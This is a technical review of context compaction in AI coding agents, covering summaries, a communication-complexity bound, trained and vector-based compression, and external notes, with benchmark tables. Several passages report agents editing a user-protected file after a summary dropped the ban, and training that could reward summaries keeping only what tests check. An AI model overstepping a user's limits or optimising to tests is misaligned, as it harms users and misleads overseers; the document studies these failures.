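| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | After removing unsupported entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
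| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

This table includes the full-history comparison that CompAct-Bench lacks. Summaries lowered reliability in three of the four settings, and the filter recovered about 40% to 70% of the loss. Average success over the three runs changed less, by −1.0 to +5.3 points. The filter removed 13% to 21% of entries and cost less than 0.2 cents per task.

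Filtering worked less well when the model that wrote the summary also judged it. Self-judging gave the best result in one setting but did worse than no filter in the other three. When Min and Chen repeated the same requests five times, the self-judge changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, while Jev changed its answer on 2.1%. These results are a reason for some caution about Gemini CLI's self-check, though checking for missing facts is a different task from checking for unsupported ones.

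The filter can't restore anything the summary left out, so it wouldn't bring back the line about seconds.

### When a summary loses a prohibition

At step 5 of the migration, the user forbade changes to one folder. Once that message is no longer recent, a harness that keeps only the original task and the latest exchanges word for word loses the ban unless the summary includes it. Losing the ban could do more harm than losing an ordinary fact, because the agent can't look it up again on disk.

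One real failure that Chen, Pan and colleagues describe is very similar to this. The agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep the calls in another. It finished the first file and should have moved on to testing. But the summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, so the agent also edited the protected file, and the tests failed.

Altered instructions appear to be a common cause of failure. Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs, and in the largest group, 15 runs, the agent followed an entry that restated the task with a different meaning. In another of their tasks, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to no.

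All of these runs kept the original instruction in the prompt word for word, so keeping an instruction isn't enough if the summary beside it contains a clearer but mistaken version. In CompAct-Bench, about a quarter of the failed runs followed a summary that had changed or lost a goal or constraint. None of these tests introduced a prohibition partway through a job and tracked it through several summaries, so they don't show how often an agent would forget the ban on the folder.

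Some safeguards against invented instructions could make this problem worse. Hermes, another open-source agent, labels each summary with a notice that it is background, not active instructions. This should make the agent less likely to carry out invented tasks, but it could also make the agent less likely to obey a real ban that survives only in the summary. Source-judged compaction might delete such a ban as unsupported, because it doesn't count user messages as sources. Min and Chen note that longer conversations would require treating earlier user messages as sources, which they haven't tested.

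Claude Code's main protection is to reload standing rules from disk. Anthropic advises putting any rule that must outlast a summary in the instruction file at the root of the project. Instruction files in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain paths, enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and are later summarised with the rest of the conversation. A rule attached to the forbidden folder should load again when the agent next opens a file there, which may be soon enough. A ban that the user types into the chat is not reloaded in either way unless someone copies it into a file.

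The harness can also enforce a limit itself, regardless of what the model remembers. On October 30, Anthropic added a setting that blocks Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the session's working directories. If the forbidden folder is outside them, the agent can't edit it with those tools, even after two summaries have dropped the ban. The setting doesn't cover shell commands, which can also change files.

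## What any shortened history must lose

A better model or a stricter check can reduce what a summary leaves out, but only up to a point. A short summary holds a limited amount of information, and its writer doesn't yet know what the agent will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the limit using communication complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how much two parties must tell each other to answer a question together.

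### Keeping items or writing a message

Tirmazi and colleagues model shortening as a game against an adversary, which represents whatever the agent will need later. They treat the history as a set of items, such as error messages, design decisions and instructions.

In the selection game, each item has a size, and the player chooses which items to keep within a fixed budget and discards the rest. The question comes only after the player has chosen, and the score, between 0 and 1, depends on how well it can be answered from the kept items. Masking old tool output is an example of this kind of selection.

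In the generation game, the player can write any message that fits the budget, including words that appear nowhere in the history. The question again comes afterwards, and a reader must answer it from the message alone. Summaries in products work this way: one model call writes the summary, and later calls read it. Selection is a special case of generation, since a list of kept items is also a message.

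The history and the question may be drawn together from a known probability distribution, in which case the player tries to keep the average error low. Alternatively, the adversary may pick the worst possible pair without seeing what the player kept.

### Alice, Bob and a single message

In the simplest setting in Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends one message without knowing the question, and Bob must answer from that message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the smallest number of bits that is always enough for Bob to answer.

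The number of bits Alice needs depends on what Bob might ask. Suppose she has the results of 1,000 tests, each a pass or a fail. If Bob only ever asks whether they all passed, one bit is enough. If he may ask about any single test, she needs all 1,000 bits. This second case is a problem called INDEX.

A counting argument shows why. There are 2^1000 possible sets of results, but fewer than 2^1000 messages shorter than 1,000 bits, so at least two different sets must produce the same message. Those two sets differ on some test, and Bob's answer about that test will be wrong for one of the sets. The message can be shorter if Bob may sometimes be wrong, but its length still grows in proportion to the number of tests.

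The main theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues is that the smallest budget for a summary equals the one-way communication complexity of the matching problem, at the same error rate. In the proof, the model that writes the summary plays Alice and the model that reads it plays Bob. Any way of summarising is therefore also a way for Alice and Bob to communicate, with the same length and the same errors, and any way for them to communicate is also a way of summarising. If the method involves random choices, the errors match for each outcome of those choices, so the average errors match too.

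This is more a restatement than a new result, but it lets engineers use bounds that computer scientists have already proved. A lower bound applies to every possible summariser, including models not yet built. An upper bound is less useful in practice, because it shows only that a good enough summary of that size exists, not that a language model can write or read it.

### When free writing needs less room

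For some questions, selection needs more room than a free message. Suppose a repository has 1,024 files and the question is exactly which ones the agent has opened. Naming one file takes 10 bits. A free message can instead be a checklist with one bit per file, or 1,024 bits in total.

Selection can only keep or drop names. Each possible history must produce a different selection, or the reader couldn't tell the histories apart. There are exactly as many possible selections as histories, so every selection must be in use, including the one that keeps all 1,024 names. Only an agent that opened every file can produce that selection, which takes up 10,240 bits. In general, with *n* possible items, selection needs log₂ *n* times as much room as storing one bit per item, which is ten times as much here.

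These are worst-case budgets. For an agent that opened 20 files, keeping the names takes only 200 bits, less than the checklist. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open which other questions have such a gap, so their result doesn't imply that summaries will beat masking in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, the two mostly performed about equally well.

### Remembering 15,000 web addresses

To compare a real product with the theoretical limit, Tirmazi and colleagues asked whether an item was in a list, because the minimum memory needed to answer that question is known. A developer asks something similar when checking whether a codebase uses a deprecated function.

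Suppose an agent has seen 15,000 items and must recognise all of them, but may wrongly recognise 1% of the items it hasn't seen. Each extra bit per item can at best halve the false positive rate, so the agent needs at least log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits per item, however long the items are. For 15,000 items, the minimum is about 12.5 kilobytes.

A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, comes fairly close to this minimum. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program applies several hash functions to the item's text. Each function gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. The positions look random, but the same text always gives the same ones, so the program can compute them again later to check for the item. If any of those bits is still 0, the item was never added. If they are all 1, the item is probably in the list, although other items may have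 set those bits by chance. A false-positive rate of 1% takes about 9.6 bits per item, or 18 kilobytes for the whole list.

Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation and used Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8 to shorten it. They stated in the prompt that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address had been in the list, and they allowed any representation that worked. They then tested the model on 200 addresses, half of them from the list, giving it only the summary each time.

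| What the model had | Size in bits | Wrongly said yes | Wrongly said no | Overall error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary, run 1 | 14,300 | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Summary, run 2 | 13,600 | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Summary, run 3 | 14,800 | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| The full list | 7,280,000 | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The summaries were no better than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. A Bloom filter of the same size, a little under one bit per address, would be wrong about 32% of the time, and the theoretical minimum is about 26%. The summaries described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing pages, Montreal and hockey, and included a warning that many answers would be wrong.

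The last row is the control, in which the model had the whole list in its context. Its 2% error rate shows that the model could answer the questions and that the summary had lost the information.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Building a Bloom filter means computing several hashes for each of 15,000 addresses, which is easy for a program but probably beyond a model that can only write text. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving agents a tool that maintains such a filter outside the context window. The service also kept little, writing summaries of only about 1,800 characters, so the test doesn't show how much it could have kept.

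The test covers one service, one model and one kind of question. It used a version of the service that summarises when the conversation passes a token threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a version in which the developer's program decides when to summarise. It also suggests writing a custom prompt if the default summary drops something a later turn needs, which helps only if the developer knows in advance what later turns will need.

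### Does the limit matter for coding?

Coding agents rarely need to recognise thousands of arbitrary strings. A summary of the payments migration has room for the line about seconds, but it is hard to pick that line out of thousands of details that might matter just as much.

The theory does describe this difficulty. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that a summary that covers the likely questions can have a low average error and still fail on a rare one. At step 61, when Claude Code would write its first summary, a question about a change of time unit looks rare. To answer every possible question, the summary would have to keep nearly every detail that the agent couldn't work out from the others.

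The theorem covers only one round of shortening. Later rounds can only lose more, so the lower bounds still hold, but the theorem doesn't show how quickly the errors grow.

The theorem also assumes that the question doesn't depend on the summary. In a real session, the agent reads the summary before deciding what to do, so the summary influences what it needs next. The worst-case lower bounds should still hold, because an adversary who can see the summary is at least as hard to satisfy as one who can't. But a summary size that is sufficient under the theorem might be too small in a real session.

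### Why keeping the original helps

All these limits arise because the history is shortened before the question is known. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that are given the question with methods that aren't, using artificial data simple enough to calculate the best possible result. One method that was given the question beat the best possible strategy without it, so having the question can matter more than summarising perfectly.

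In the test-results example, suppose Alice keeps her data and Bob can write to her. He sends the number of the test, which takes about 10 bits, and she sends back one bit. Roughgarden uses INDEX to show how much of the difficulty comes from allowing only one message. An agent can ask for what it needs, as Bob does here, if its harness saves the full history to disk and makes it searchable. A text search for a web address in the saved list would give the right answer every time and add very little to the context.

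Some questions require a lot of communication even when both sides can exchange messages. One is whether two lists share any entries, which an agent might need to answer when checking a project's dependencies against a list of packages with known vulnerabilities. But if both lists are on disk, the agent can run a program that compares them and returns only the matches, so neither list has to enter the context window.

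Another option is to write a new summary from the full history for each question, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Caching could reduce the $8 input cost but not the $5 output cost.

Some products already keep the full history. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stores it in a file and gives the agent a reference to that file after each summary. Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery* that the agent can search the file "if the agent knows that it needs more details".

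#### A saved history that didn't help

That condition may be hard to meet. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had the OpenCode harness save the full history before each summary and tell the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, where agents reimplement machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with ordinary summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, but this is weak evidence of harm because the test used only three papers, with two runs on each. The saved history didn't clearly improve results on the other two benchmarks either.

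Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are an easy test for summaries, because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its own files, so a saved history adds little.

To measure how often summaries lose user instructions, the researchers took 44 recorded Claude Code sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, each with at least one summary, and checked which of 269 user constraints survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints overall. They lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. The user's ban on one folder is a limit of this last kind, so it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of disappearing at each summary. A saved history would still contain the ban, but nothing in the summary would prompt the agent to search for it.

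#### Letting the harness choose after the request

The harness can look things up instead. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, which keeps the full history and chooses parts of it for each new user request. It favours parts that the model paid attention to earlier and parts that share names with the request, such as a file or function name. It always includes the user's messages, so the ban would stay.

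On SWE-Together, a coding test with simulated users, RECAP scored 28.5 with the Qwen3-Coder model, compared with 28.7 for summaries and 24.4 for the full history. RECAP took 0.02 seconds to choose what to keep, compared with 7.67 seconds to write a summary, but it left about three times as much text in the context. On 70% of new requests, it brought back something it had left out earlier. That doesn't prove the agent needed the material, but a harness that had deleted it couldn't have brought it back.

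RECAP makes a new selection only when the user sends a message. The migration runs from step 5 to step 140 without one, so nothing would prompt the harness to bring back the changelog for the timeout edit.

Yang and colleagues also describe two failures from a version that didn't protect user messages or recent edits. In one, the harness dropped the task description, and the agent invented a different problem, spent about twenty steps searching for files that didn't exist, and made an unrelated edit. In the other, the agent lost the record of its own fix, found the corrected code, and concluded there was nothing left to do. Both times, the agent could have recovered the missing information with ordinary tools, but it "had no signal that anything needed recovering".

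## Agents that decide for themselves what to keep

With a 200,000-token window, Claude Code writes its first summary at step 61 of the payments migration, regardless of what the agent is doing. Suppose that at step 58 the agent changes how the code sends refunds, at step 59 a refund test fails, and at step 60 the agent finds two more calls that need the same change. It has fixed one of them when the harness interrupts it for a summary. The summary may leave out the error message, or list the refund code as finished while one call still uses the old form. The agent could have safely discarded most of its recent history at step 57, when the previous file was done and its tests were passing.

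Better timing wouldn't preserve the line about seconds, because a summary at step 57 could omit it just as easily. When to shorten the history and what to keep are separate decisions, and fixed rules handle both badly. A token threshold triggers shortening regardless of the agent's progress, while masking hides observations without checking what they contain. Researchers have therefore tried letting the agent make both decisions, first by giving it tools and instructions and later by training it.

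### Giving a subtask its own context

An agent can keep bulky material out of its history by handing a subtask to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The subagent does the searching and reading and returns only its result. If a subagent handles steps 10 to 19 of the migration, including the changelog, and returns a 500-token answer, the main history is 24,500 tokens shorter for the remaining 121 calls. That saves about 3 million of the job's 26.4 million input tokens.

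Facts can get lost both when the main agent hands off a task and when the subagent reports back. An ordinary subagent starts with an empty history and only the instructions the main agent writes for it. If those instructions omit the ban on one folder, the subagent may edit files there. If the subagent's answer lists the renamed functions but omits the new time unit, the main agent never sees the unit. Splitting closely connected edits among subagents also seemed to hurt results in small tests by Mohammadi and colleagues.

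*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a "branch" tool, which starts a subtask, and a "return" tool, which ends it with a message. The branch begins with the main thread's history, so the folder ban isn't lost when the subtask starts. When the agent calls "return", the harness deletes everything between the two calls and keeps only the message. The history before the branch never changes, so the provider can still use its cached copy.

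The agent writes the return message while the changelog is still in its context, which is better than recalling it fifty steps later. But it chooses what to include based on the subtask it has just finished, which may give no sign that a timeout matters.

Sun and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. When they rewarded only success, the agent learned to do too much bulky work in the main thread or to stay in a branch after finishing its subtask. The share of SWE-bench Verified runs that finished within the limit fell from 78% to 61%. After they added penalties for filling more than half of the main thread's window and for straying from a branch's subtask, the share rose to 96%.

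They also used the same reinforcement learning to train agents that kept their full history or relied on ordinary summaries. All the agents used the Seed-OSS-36B model.

| Agent | Context window | SWE-bench Verified, before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 32K | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327K | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 32K, refilled up to ten times | 48.8% | 55.0% |
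| Folding, rewarded for success only | 32K, up to ten branches | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with the penalties | 32K, up to ten branches | 49.2% | 58.0% |

Before training, folding was barely better than summarising. After training, it scored 0.6 points higher than the full-history agent, a difference of three bugs in 500. More importantly, it matched that agent with a tenth of the context window, although it needed 97 tool calls per task instead of 55. The gain was larger in web research, where folding scored 62% and the trained full-history agent scored 54%.

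### Compaction as a tool

An agent can also shorten its history without leaving the main thread, by calling for a summary when it judges the moment right. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make that judgment without being trained to. Its system, SelfCompact, asks the model at intervals whether to summarise, and gives it a short list of conditions for deciding. The model should summarise if it has settled a subtask or is converging on an answer, and continue if it is partway through an argument or stuck. It has to quote evidence from its history for each condition. If it decides to continue, the harness removes the question, so checking adds very little overhead.

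Letting the model choose when to summarise beat summarising at a fixed threshold only when the model had the list of conditions. On three web-research tests, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 36.6% with no compaction and 41.5% with a summary whenever the context reached 30% of the window. When it chose the timing without the conditions, it scored 41.0%. With them, it scored 46.4% at about half the cost of no compaction, and most of its summaries came well before the 30% mark.

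An experiment on competition maths suggests that the timing of summaries matters a great deal. Li and colleagues tracked a small model's answers through twelve rounds of summarising at fixed intervals. Of the summaries that changed whether the answer was right, 40% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, though no real agent could follow that rule because it requires knowing the answer.

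The SelfCompact paper includes no tests on code. In later tests on SWE-bench Verified, part of the AutoCompact work described below, SelfCompact improved on keeping the full history by only 1.3 points.

### Training the summary on the final result

Instructions can improve the timing, but they don't teach a model which details its later self will need. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train the model on the consequences of its own summaries. The procedure has three steps:

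1. The agent works on a task. Whenever fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context budget remain, it writes a summary and continues from that and its last two steps, up to three times per task.
2. When the attempt ends, the training system gives it one score, based on whether the task was done correctly.
3. That score counts toward every token the model wrote, in the summaries as well as in the actions.

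Training makes the agent more likely to write summaries that lead to a correct fix and less likely to write ones that lead to a failure. The summaries aren't scored separately, because a hand-written measure might reward details that don't help the agent continue.

Working out how much credit each summary deserves is harder. The training process handles each stretch between summaries separately. Without a correction, it would treat the final result as if it came at the end of every stretch, and early summaries would get too much credit. A second model, the critic, estimates at each token how well the attempt is likely to turn out. From these estimates and the final score, the training process calculates a token's advantage, *A*, which measures how much better or worse things went than the critic expected. It then reduces the advantage according to *N*, the number of tokens the model wrote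 in later stretches:

adjusted advantage = *λ*^*N* × *A*

Here *λ* is slightly below 1. For a response length of 10,000 tokens, the paper's formula gives a *λ* of about 0.99993, so a summary followed by 10,000 tokens of work gets about half the credit it would otherwise get.

The researchers used 200 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They gave GLM-4.7-Flash a budget of 64,000 tokens and the larger GLM-4.5-Air a budget of 80,000. Each score is an average of three runs.

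| Training | Summaries during the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | no | 47.3% | 14.6% | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None | yes | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | yes | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With summaries, but no credit to their tokens | yes | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
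| CompactionRL | yes | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The full method scored 5.5 and 6.6 points higher on SWE-bench than an untrained summary. Of the 6.6 points, which were for Air, 2.7 came from ordinary practice at the tasks, 2.0 from practice at continuing from summaries, and 1.9 from giving credit to the summary tokens. The last gain is about four problems out of 200, so it could be partly luck. On Terminal-Bench, giving credit to the summaries accounted for nearly all the improvement.

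During training, Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed when their tokens received credit, and shorter when they didn't. In one task, a model trained without compaction wrote a summary that listed an old database failure as the current test result. A later run had passed, but the agent kept debugging the old failure.

Air's SWE-bench score also depended on the details of the credit calculation. It fell from 66.4% to 63.0% without the adjustment for later tokens, and to 60.0%, almost the untrained level, when training didn't weight every token equally.

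This kind of training can teach a model to keep only what affects the tests. A summary that left out the line about seconds or the ban on the folder could still get a full score.

### Choosing the moment and the passage

CompactionRL still starts each summary at a token threshold and replaces nearly everything. *SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a tool that compresses any run of steps it names. For example, the agent could shorten ten steps of test logs and leave the changelog alone. The agent also writes a note of the remaining work, and the harness places it at the end of the history.

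To teach the model to use the tool, Gao and colleagues collected successful runs in which GPT-5.1 had chosen when to compress and written the summaries. They trained the model to imitate these runs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Some steps in successful runs earned no credit, including compressions that removed too little or came too late.

Training raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.6% to 60.2% with a 32,000-token budget. The untrained model solved 51.6% with a 256,000-token window. The trained agent took 24% more steps than the untrained one but read 5% fewer tokens in total, whereas most earlier methods increased the total.

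The paper has no test of the same model writing its own summaries without training. In the closest run, GPT-5.1 made every compression decision for the untrained model, which solved 58.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from good compression, and training mainly let the smaller model compress well by itself. Letting the model choose when to compress added at most three points, as did letting it choose which parts of the history to summarise. A version that compressed only at a threshold solved 57.4%, and one that always summarised the whole history solved 57.6%. Even after extra training to encourage early compression, only 15% of the 30B model's compressions came before the budget was running low.

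In *AutoCompact*, which focuses more on timing, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the untrained model rarely summarised early, even when its prompt contained rules for doing so. They had GPT-5.5-Codex monitor the model's runs and correct three kinds of mistake: summarising at the wrong moment, leaving something out of the summary, and ignoring the summary afterwards, for example by repeating a finished search. The harness carried out each corrected action, and the run continued from there. They trained the model on 1,052 of these runs, then used reinforcement learning with task success as the only reward.

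They used Qwen3-Coder-30B again and compared several methods in the same harness.

| Method | Context | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history, untrained | 256K | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Summaries at a threshold, untrained | 16K | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | 16K | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact, untrained | 256K | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoCompact, imitation only | 256K | 32.2% | 21.7% |
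| AutoCompact | 256K | 39.6% | 24.5% |

AutoCompact did best by a wide margin, but the comparison with CompactionRL isn't fair because CompactionRL had a sixteenth as much context. The harness also matters more than any method in the table. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the same model solved 51.6% of the same benchmark without training, 12 percentage points more than AutoCompact reached after training.

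Reinforcement learning improved the summaries as well as the score. The share of summaries that failed to name a next action fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. In one run before this training, the summary contained all the necessary information, including an unresolved syntax error, but still recommended finishing, and the fix failed with a syntax error.

#### Learning to delegate

Training can also teach a model to use subagents. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) gives a model only two tools, one to read part of a document and one to start a fresh copy of itself with any instructions it chooses. Each copy has 8,000 tokens of context. Untrained models used these tools badly. Some tried to read the whole document in one context, while Claude Opus 4.6 created so many subagents that a 100-question test used up $300.

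Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B to imitate synthetic examples of good delegation. In these examples, the model repeatedly splits a document in half when order doesn't matter, and passes a running result from one copy of itself to the next when it does. Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning, but the model learned simpler strategies that scored worse.

The tests used long-document questions, not code. On OOLONG-synth, which asks for counts and comparisons across a whole document, these were the scores:

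| Document length | 10K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, whole document in context | 71.8% | 60.0% | 53.9% | 55.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained, whole document | 53.6% | 38.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B, trained, 8K per copy | 60.6% | 53.5% | 56.1% | 46.4% | 47.0% |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on documents of more than 40,000 tokens. That holds at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but at 160,000 the small model was nine points behind. With only 30 questions at each length, none of these gaps is very certain. Sandlund reports no comparison with an untrained summary.

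Repeated handoffs can lose information. In another test, the task was to find the most common words in a document, and the trained model's score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Each copy passed on only part of its word counts, so words that were common overall dropped out.

### Better memory or more practice?

Training on hundreds of bugs may raise a model's score by making it better at fixing bugs, even if it has learned nothing about managing its context. Three of the papers checked for this by switching off the trained model's ability to shorten the history.

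| System and model | Untrained, full history | Trained, shortening off | Trained, shortening on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air | 59.5% | 61.8% | 66.4% |
| SWE-MeM, Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| AutoCompact, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30.4% | about 38% | 39.6% |

These are all SWE-bench Verified scores, and the full-history runs had windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The AutoCompact figure of 38% is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that summarising added 1.9 points with a budget of $4 per task, and the estimate is the final score minus those points.

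The objection is largely right about SWE-MeM's small model and AutoCompact. The small model kept about five sixths of its improvement without the compression tool, probably because it had learned from successful runs by a much stronger model. AutoCompact also kept most of its gain without summarising, although summarising helped far more on small budgets, adding 19.9 points at 10 cents per task. CompactionRL lost about two thirds of its gain when the agent couldn't summarise.

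Switching the feature off probably makes it look more valuable than it is, because a model trained with short histories may be worse at using long ones. A fairer test trains a second model in the same way but with its full history. Sun and colleagues did this for folding, which scored 0.6 points higher. Li, Hou and colleagues did something similar with a 160,000-token window, and CompactionRL scored 66.4% against 64.0%, a difference of about five problems out of 200. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report this test.

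Trained shortening therefore seems to make an agent about as accurate as one with its full history, perhaps slightly more so, while using a much smaller window. This helps a lot with models that have small windows and jobs that would overflow any window, but less with a 140-step migration on a model that can hold a million tokens.

### What the makers have trained

Commercial coding models now get this kind of training too, but their makers publish much less about it. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". Codex compacts the session as many times as the task requires, and OpenAI reported that the model had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

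The new model solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 58.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8%. These results don't isolate the effect of the training, because OpenAI ran every test with compaction on, gave the new model a higher reasoning setting, and published no version without the training.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses more about its method, which is close to CompactionRL's. Composer 2, which Cursor built on the open model Kimi K2.5, writes its own summaries during training, and the final reward applies to every token in the chain. On hard tasks it often summarises several times. Cursor says this consistently reduced errors and used far fewer tokens compared with a separate summary prompt, but gives no figures. GLM-5.2's developers used CompactionRL itself in training it.

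Kimi K2.5's makers also trained it to call subagents, according to Sandlund, though the training didn't cover the subagents' own work. OpenAI has trained models to work in groups as well. Sandlund thinks Anthropic and Google probably do the same, but bases this only on their product announcements.

A model trained to continue from summaries may not choose when to write them. Codex and Claude Code trigger summaries at a token threshold, so the interruption at step 61 could still happen.

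### Compressing old text into vectors

The methods described so far leave the agent with ordinary text. Before processing a token, a model turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers that can hold more information than one token. Some researchers therefore train an encoder to pack several tokens into one vector, which the model takes directly as input. The history takes up less room and nobody has to choose which sentences to delete, but people can't read the result.

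Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues (*On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents*, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, packing every four tokens of a long observation into one vector. It worked well when the model answered a single question. On a reading test, the trained model gave exact answers 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the untrained model. It could still find a function from its description in 8,000 tokens of code.

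Compressing the history into vectors failed when the model had to work as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model fixed 19 of 500 bugs with ordinary text and 7 with vectors. A version trained on the same kind of task without compression fixed 86, but the comparison isn't fair because that training changed the whole model. The compressed histories let the agent take 40% more steps, but the extra steps evidently didn't help it fix more bugs.

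Gelvan and colleagues suggest two causes. The vectors didn't preserve exact strings, so the model sometimes reproduced a web address or file path with a small mistake, and such mistakes compound over many steps. The training also rewarded the encoder only for helping with the next action, which didn't encourage it to keep facts for later, such as the line about seconds.

*Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (Zou, Wang and Hao, 2026) addresses the loss of exact strings by compressing less of the history. The agent's own reasoning and actions stay as text, as do the latest three observations, since an edit often has to quote a file exactly. Only older observations become vectors, at about sixteen tokens each. The training also penalises the model for behaving differently from the original model on ordinary text.

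| | Qwen3-4B, bugs fixed | Tokens per call | SWE-Master-4B, bugs fixed | Tokens per call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, full text | 14.5% | 43,600 | 27.5% | 51,800 |
| Adapted model, full text | 13.2% | 50,900 | 24.3% | – |
| Adapted model, old observations as vectors | 12.1% | 24,800 | 21.8% | 22,200 |
| Original model, old observations masked | 12.2% | 20,100 | 17.6% | – |

This avoids the collapse that Gelvan and colleagues saw, but it still reduces accuracy. For SWE-Master, more than half of the loss came from adapting the model, before any compression. Vectors worked better than masking for SWE-Master but not for Qwen3. Keeping recent text exact was crucial. When every observation was compressed, Qwen3 fixed 37 bugs instead of 68, and SWE-Master fixed 51 instead of 111.

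The best result came with a 32,000-token limit, where Qwen3 fixed 42 of 199 bugs using vectors, compared with 26 using masking and 31 in its original form. With a 64,000-token limit, none of the methods fixed more than 36. Doubling the limit shouldn't make the vector version worse, so some of its lead at 32,000 was probably luck. Vectors also gave only a small speed advantage over the original model. One graphics processor finished 63 tasks an hour with vectors, 65 with masking and 58 with the original model.

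In the migration, the changelog would become vectors three steps after the agent read it. In a separate test at sixteen tokens per vector, the encoder's original model could repeat only 15% of the strings quoted in later actions. The changelog's vectors might still retain the general sense that timeouts had changed, which could be enough to make the agent reopen the file. But "seconds" and "milliseconds" are very similar words used in very similar contexts, and the agent has to avoid mixing them up.

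## Notes, files and instruction files kept outside the window

At step 12 of the payments migration, the agent could note in a file that version 2 counts timeouts in seconds. Masking, truncation and bad summaries wouldn't affect the note, because it isn't part of the history. But a note on disk has no effect on the model until something copies it back into the window, and the agent doesn't need this one until step 140.

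### Four operations, and how each can fail

Using an external store, such as a notes file or a database, involves four operations.

| Operation | In the migration | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent saves the line about seconds at step 12 | It judges the line unimportant, or saves a guess as a fact |
| Find | At step 140, the agent locates the line | It has no reason to look, or searches for the wrong word |
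| Read back | The harness copies the line into the window | The file is too long and gets cut, or the line is lost among others |
| Update | Someone corrects the line if the library changes again | Old and new versions sit side by side, or only the old one survives |

A saved fact helps only if the agent writes it, finds it and reads it back. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent retrieves the fact 73% of the time, slightly better than the rate for one round of summarising in CompAct-Bench.

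Finding is often the weakest of the four, because the agent needs a reason to search. A harness can skip the search by loading the whole store automatically, which works for a page of notes but not for a saved history of 365,000 tokens.

### MemGPT and L2MAC

Both early systems date from October 2023, when GPT-4's standard window held 8,192 tokens. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a technique from operating systems, which move data between a small main memory and a large disk.

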